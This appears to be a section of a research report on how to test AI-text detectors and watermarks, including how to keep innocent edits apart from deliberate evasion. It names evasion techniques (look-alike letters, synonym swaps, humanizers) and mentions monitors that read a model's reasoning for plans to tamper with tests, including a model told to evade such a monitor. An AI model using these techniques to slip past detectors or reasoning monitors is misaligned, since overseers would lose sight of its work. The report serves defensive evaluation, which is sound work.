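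In the example with 10,000 texts, requesting the original of all 3,705 flagged texts would be burdensome but would not accuse anyone. Using the detector records, the institution would then send 245 cases to human review, if the evidence is independent. Punishing all 245 people would mean punishing about 65 innocent ones. Suppose the reviewers find another piece of independent evidence, again for 40% of launderers and 2% of others. That leaves about 72 laundered texts and one innocent one, so the probability that a remaining text was laundered is about 98%. If the institution punished only these cases, it would punish about one launderer in seven.

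The consultant's client in Lyon may not need to prove laundering, because the contract promised the consultant's own work. If the consultant's earliest draft turns out to be a finished report from a chatbot, he has broken the contract, whether he translated the report to hide its source or because the client reads French.

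## Designing a test that reports innocent and hostile changes separately

To weigh the harm of a wrongful accusation against that of a missed offence, an operator needs to know how often the monitor makes each mistake. Test designers measure those rates, and they have to decide whether to report results for ordinary edits and deliberate evasion together or separately.

### The case for separate results

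Google DeepMind has put invisible watermarks on more than ten billion AI-generated images and video frames. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe that system and distinguish two of its goals. Robustness means that the mark survives a random everyday change of reasonable strength, such as cropping or compression. Security includes surviving the worst change that an attacker can find. For text, a tester can calculate a version of each from the same results:

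average detection rate = p₁ × TPR₁ + p₂ × TPR₂ + …

worst-case detection rate = the smallest of TPR₁, TPR₂, …

TPR₁ is the share of texts the monitor catches after the first kind of change, and p₁ is that change's share of all the changes people make.

The two figures can differ widely. Shill and Nandi ran Binoculars on machine texts altered in 11 ways, and its unweighted average detection rate was 62%. After the most damaging change, swapping in look-alike letters, it caught only 16%. Cleaning the text would mostly undo that swap, but the next most damaging change, synonym substitution, still cut detection to 30%. An opponent who learns which change works has no reason to use the others, and may find a more damaging one that wasn't tested.

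An average also hides rare failures. If 3% of rewritten AI texts come from people trying to evade a monitor, a monitor that catches none of those texts but 90% of the rest still catches 87% overall.

A worst-case detection rate leaves out false alarms, because it covers only texts that the monitor should flag. In the study by Karr and colleagues, Pangram caught less than 4% of humanized AI rewrites and flagged 64% of lightly refined human abstracts. The worst-case rate would include only the first figure. They conclude that honest editing currently carries more risk of punishment than malicious evasion.

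Reporting the results separately also lets researchers limit their claims to what they tested. *TRACEMARK* (2026) describes a watermark that identifies which user asked an AI image editor for a change. The paper reports how well the mark survives requested edits and states that it does not evaluate resistance to deliberate removal.

### The case for a single test

Many robustness tests do not separate innocent changes from hostile ones, and their lists of attacks show how hard it would be to sort edits by motive. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) lists 11 "adversarial attacks", including British spelling, so a London editor's change from "color" to "colour" would count as an attack. Liang and colleagues count contractions and typing mistakes as attacks on a watermark. *DetectRL* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) classes polishing and translation into another language and back as "paraphrase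 attacks", though it describes both as common in everyday use.

Golowich and Moitra (2025), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, give a mathematical reason for setting one standard for innocent and hostile changes. They argue that a watermark should survive changes to a constant fraction of the text, however long the text is. An attacker can easily replace 5% of the words with synonyms without hurting the quality much, and an honest editor who only wants to improve the text will also change words at a roughly constant rate.

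A watermark that could survive only √n changes in a text of n words would tolerate about 17 changes in 300 words and 55 in 3,000. An editor who changes 5% of the words makes 15 changes in the short text and 150 in the long one, so the watermark would survive in the first and could fail in the second, even though nobody had attacked it. Golowich and Moitra prove that a watermark can survive a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an opponent chooses them. Their proof requires a standard cryptographic assumption, a large vocabulary and sufficiently unpredictable text.

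Up to that fraction, the editor's motive makes no difference and one test is enough. But a one-way translation can replace nearly every word, and a determined opponent can also edit beyond that limit or use a model without a watermark. Golowich and Moitra accept this, and say that robust watermarks are aimed at "honest" or "lazy" adversaries, such as a student who has a chatbot write an essay just before the deadline. Their argument supports the same minimum standard for honest and lazy editors, but it doesn't establish how well the watermark works against anyone with more time or skill.

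Research on images gives some support to testing every system on both kinds of change. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence that image classifiers fail on malicious alterations and on random noise for the same underlying reason. It recommends that people who develop defences against attacks also test them on ordinary corruption. A developer can run both tests without averaging the results.

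### Separating changes by the tester's instructions

Ordinary and hostile edits overlap, which is a serious problem when judging a real submission. A test can avoid this problem because the instructions set each participant's purpose. One group rewrites texts for readers and never sees the monitor's scores. Another group tries to get texts past the monitor. If both groups use the same paraphraser, its effects appear in both results.

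Crossing these groups with the two kinds of text gives six cells.

| | Text the monitor should flag | Text it should leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| No change | An essay by a chatbot | An essay by a student |
| Permitted changes | The chatbot's essay after ordinary polishing or translation | The student's essay after the same polishing or translation |
| Purpose-built rewriting | The chatbot's essay, rewritten to get past the monitor | The student's essay, humanized for fear of a false flag |

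A forger may also alter innocent text to make the monitor flag it. Gowal and colleagues list forgery and removing the mark as an attacker's two main objectives. A tester should report forgery separately from the last cell, because a forger wants the text flagged and a cautious student does not.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might need to flag text containing a plan to tamper with a test. A permitted change might be to summarize that text, and the hostile tester might be a model instructed to evade the monitor.

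### Fixing the rule before labelling the texts

Which column a text belongs in depends on the operator's rule. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, took 1,800 human texts and had four models write or rewrite matching versions. The table shows how often two detectors flagged them at a threshold meant to flag 1% of the human originals.

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 91.2% | 93.5% |
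| Written by AI, then rewritten by the same model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by AI | 30.8% | 15.1% |

Perrone and Romano describe the last row as a steep fall in detection, which is correct if the rule bans AI. If the rule lets people have AI rewrite their own work, the figures in that row are false-positive rates. Binoculars then does better than Fast-DetectGPT, although its rate of 15.1% is still far too high.

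Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, ask test designers to state what use of AI is acceptable, how they assume people produced the texts, and how an attacker might depart from that assumption. They also ask designers to set the percentage of AI-written words at which a document counts as AI-written. An essay with 30% AI wording counts if the limit is 20%, but not if it is 50%. To study such cases, they recorded every edit and prompt while 99 people wrote more than 350 texts, many of them with a language model.

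The two columns should also differ only in the feature under test. Zhou and Zhan built matching sets of human and AI posts about disasters, but in the first version, stray labels such as "earthquake" remained in 43% of the original human posts and 31% of the factual AI posts. After they removed the labels, a simple program that used seven surface features, such as length and punctuation, still separated those two groups with an AUROC of 0.784. Wang and colleagues cite similar work in which line breaks alone separated human from machine text in several scientific collections. A tester can run a crude program like this first, and if it does well, the test may be measuring an accidental difference in how the texts were prepared.

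### One threshold for every row

The tester sets the threshold on unchanged texts that the monitor should not flag, then keeps it fixed for all six cells. If paraphrasing raised every score by 0.2, for human and machine texts alike, a new threshold chosen for the paraphrased texts would also rise by 0.2, and the test would show no harm. But the monitor in actual use would still have the original threshold, so it would flag many more innocent people.

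Gowal and colleagues use one threshold for all changes because a working system has to choose one, and they say neglecting this has made earlier robustness results too optimistic. An operator who will use separate thresholds in practice, such as one for polished essays and another for unpolished ones, should fix all of them before the test. Each text should then be tested with the threshold it would get in practice, including when a student falsely says an essay is polished.

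The texts used to set the threshold should not appear in the test. Zhou and Zhan set theirs on posts about other disasters. They also distinguish the detection rate at a threshold fixed in advance from the rate at whichever threshold turns out to work best on the test results. Only the fixed-threshold rate predicts what an operator will get. Among the 14 detector set-ups they tested without retraining, the highest detection rate at their strict fixed threshold was 3.6%.

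The tester needs an estimate of how often people make each permitted change. It is better to test equal numbers of polished, translated and shortened texts, then weight the results by the estimated frequencies. If only 2% of writers translate their work, a sample of 1,000 texts in natural proportions would contain about 20 translations, too few to measure a false-positive rate.

### Hostile testing as a role and a budget

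A detection rate against an opponent means little without a description of what the opponent could do. Gowal and colleagues describe an attacker by objective, knowledge, access and resources. *RAID* assumes an attacker who has one attempt and knows nothing about the detector. Liang and colleagues give their attacker samples of watermarked and unmarked text but no access to the program that checks for the watermark.

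A university might define two roles: a student with one evening, a free rewriting tool and no access to the detector's scores, and a company that sells rewriting, knows how the detector works, and has a week and 500 scored attempts. The report can publish these descriptions and the results, while the rewritten texts stay with the people who repair the monitor. A result of 60% against the student doesn't show how the detector would perform against the company, and a result against the company doesn't show the most a better-funded opponent could achieve. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

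The hostile testers also have to preserve the meaning, since anyone can get past a monitor by submitting a different text. Similarity scores help to check this. On one such measure, Shill and Nandi found that texts altered by synonym substitution scored 0.92 against the originals and paraphrased texts scored 0.87. However, a text can lose the word "not" and still score highly, so someone should also check figures, names and quotations and read a sample in full.

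The same check applies to permitted changes, because a paraphrase of a model's reasoning can drop the plan that made the reasoning worth flagging. The tester should report how many texts fail the check and leave those texts out of the detection rates.

### Intervals, languages and lengths

A rate of zero can come from a test that was too small. *IdeaLens* reports a check on 10,000 web pages from April 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Its own detector flagged 0.01% of them, or one page, and three others flagged none. A result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.04% when the test has 10,000 pages, and as high as 3.6% when it has 100.

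Those limits come from 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges calculated so that about 95 in 100 such ranges would contain the true rate. The threshold is also uncertain, because the tester sets it using a limited sample. To account for this, Shill and Nandi draw 1,000 random resamples of their texts and set the threshold again in each.

Results can differ greatly by text length. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR's rose from 24% to 74%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts. Reporting six cells for each combination of three languages and three lengths requires 54 results, or 54,000 texts at 1,000 per result. An operator who cannot collect that many should test fewer languages and make no claim about the others.

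### Two monitors compared

The results below are invented. Each cell covers 1,000 texts and gives the 95% interval in brackets. The hostile testers knew how both monitors worked and had two days and 200 scored attempts.

| | Monitor A, TPR | Monitor B, TPR | Monitor A, FPR | Monitor B, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92% (90–94) | 72% (69–75) | 1.0% (0.5–1.8) | 1.0% (0.5–1.8) |
| Permitted changes | 86% (84–88) | 66% (63–69) | 1.5% (0.9–2.5) | 4.0% (3.0–5.4) |
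| Purpose-built rewriting | 20% (18–23) | 48% (45–51) | 3.0% (2.1–4.3) | 8.0% (6.5–9.8) |

Monitor A has the better average detection rate, 66% against 62%, even if all three rows count equally. But it catches less than half as many of the texts that someone rewrote to get past it.

A conference should probably choose A. Suppose it receives 9,000 innocent reviews, 3,000 of them polished as the rule permits, and 1,000 AI-written ones. Of the AI-written reviews, 600 are unchanged, 370 have had ordinary edits and 30 have been through purpose-built rewriting. A would catch about 876 of the AI-written reviews and wrongly flag 105 innocent ones, while B would catch about 691 and wrongly flag 180. A's weakness against purpose-built rewriting would account for about eight of the AI-written reviews it misses.

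B could suit a shopping site where organised sellers post reviews they have rewritten to get past monitors. Of 1,000 such reviews, A would catch about 200 and B about 480. B would also flag more honest customers, but the site might accept that if a flag only means that a moderator reads the review before it appears.

### What current benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a shared set of texts on which researchers compare detectors. The benchmarks below each cover part of the grid.

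| Benchmark | Ordinary and hostile changes | Human texts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | One list of 11 "attacks" | Changed versions exist, but the paper reports detection on machine text | 5% FPR on human text |
| DetectRL | Everyday polishing and translation listed as attacks | Changed, then compared with unchanged machine text | Chosen again for each condition |
| DetectRL-X | Polishing, expanding and condensing kept apart from attacks | AI-refined human text can have its own category | 1% FPR on separate training texts |
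| ARB | AI rewriting treated mainly as ordinary assistance | One version rewritten by AI | 1% FPR on human text |
| CrisisFake | AI proofreading of human posts, no hostile rewriting | One version proofread by AI | Fixed on other disasters |

Wu, Zhan and colleagues were right to alter human texts, but their conclusion that this hardly affects detectors is unreliable. Shill and Nandi point out that choosing a new threshold for each condition prevents the test from showing a rise in false positives. They also found that 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled human in one of DetectRL's prepared test sets were machine-written.

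*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the six cells. It covers eight languages and four lengths, and separates ordinary refinement from attacks. Its results include a real example of the pattern in the invented table. On a measure that combines both kinds of error at a 1% false-positive threshold, the detector GECScore got 77.7% after refinement and Binoculars got 51.6%. After paraphrase attacks, GECScore fell to 33.6%, behind Binoculars at 41.1%. A detector that flagged nothing would get 33.3% on equal numbers of human and AI texts, so GECScore had become almost useless. The leaderboard averages eight such results and ranks GECScore fourth and Binoculars sixth. However, the paper's "attacks" include translation into another language and back, which an honest writer might also use.

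Newer work still often leaves the human texts unaltered. *Triospect* (2026) introduces a collection of 16,000 texts that groups human editing with commercial humanizers, and compares the altered AI texts with unaltered human ones. Baidya and colleagues did not rewrite their human texts, so the scores for those texts could not have changed, yet they describe the constant scores as "validating experimental design".

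### Recommendations for reporting

Shill and Nandi end their study with seven recommendations for people who test detectors:

1. Apply each change to human texts as well, and report how many of them the detector then flags.
2. Report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate, with confidence intervals.
3. State which models wrote the machine texts, since this can affect the results more than any edit.
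4. Report results by text length.
5. Report each family of detectors separately, because a change that defeats one may barely affect another.
6. Remove zero-width characters and repeated spaces, replace look-alike letters using a table suited to the expected ones, and say whether the texts were cleaned.
7. Study changes that cleaning cannot undo, especially synonym substitution.

Following this list would fix most of the faults in the benchmarks above, but it would not fill the bottom row of the grid, because it does not ask for a separate result against testers who adapt to the monitor. Shill and Nandi's own experiments covered only English and left out rewriting by models trained for evasion. A company that tests its watermark under the European code needs the bottom row anyway, because the code sets a weaker requirement for attacks than for typical processing.
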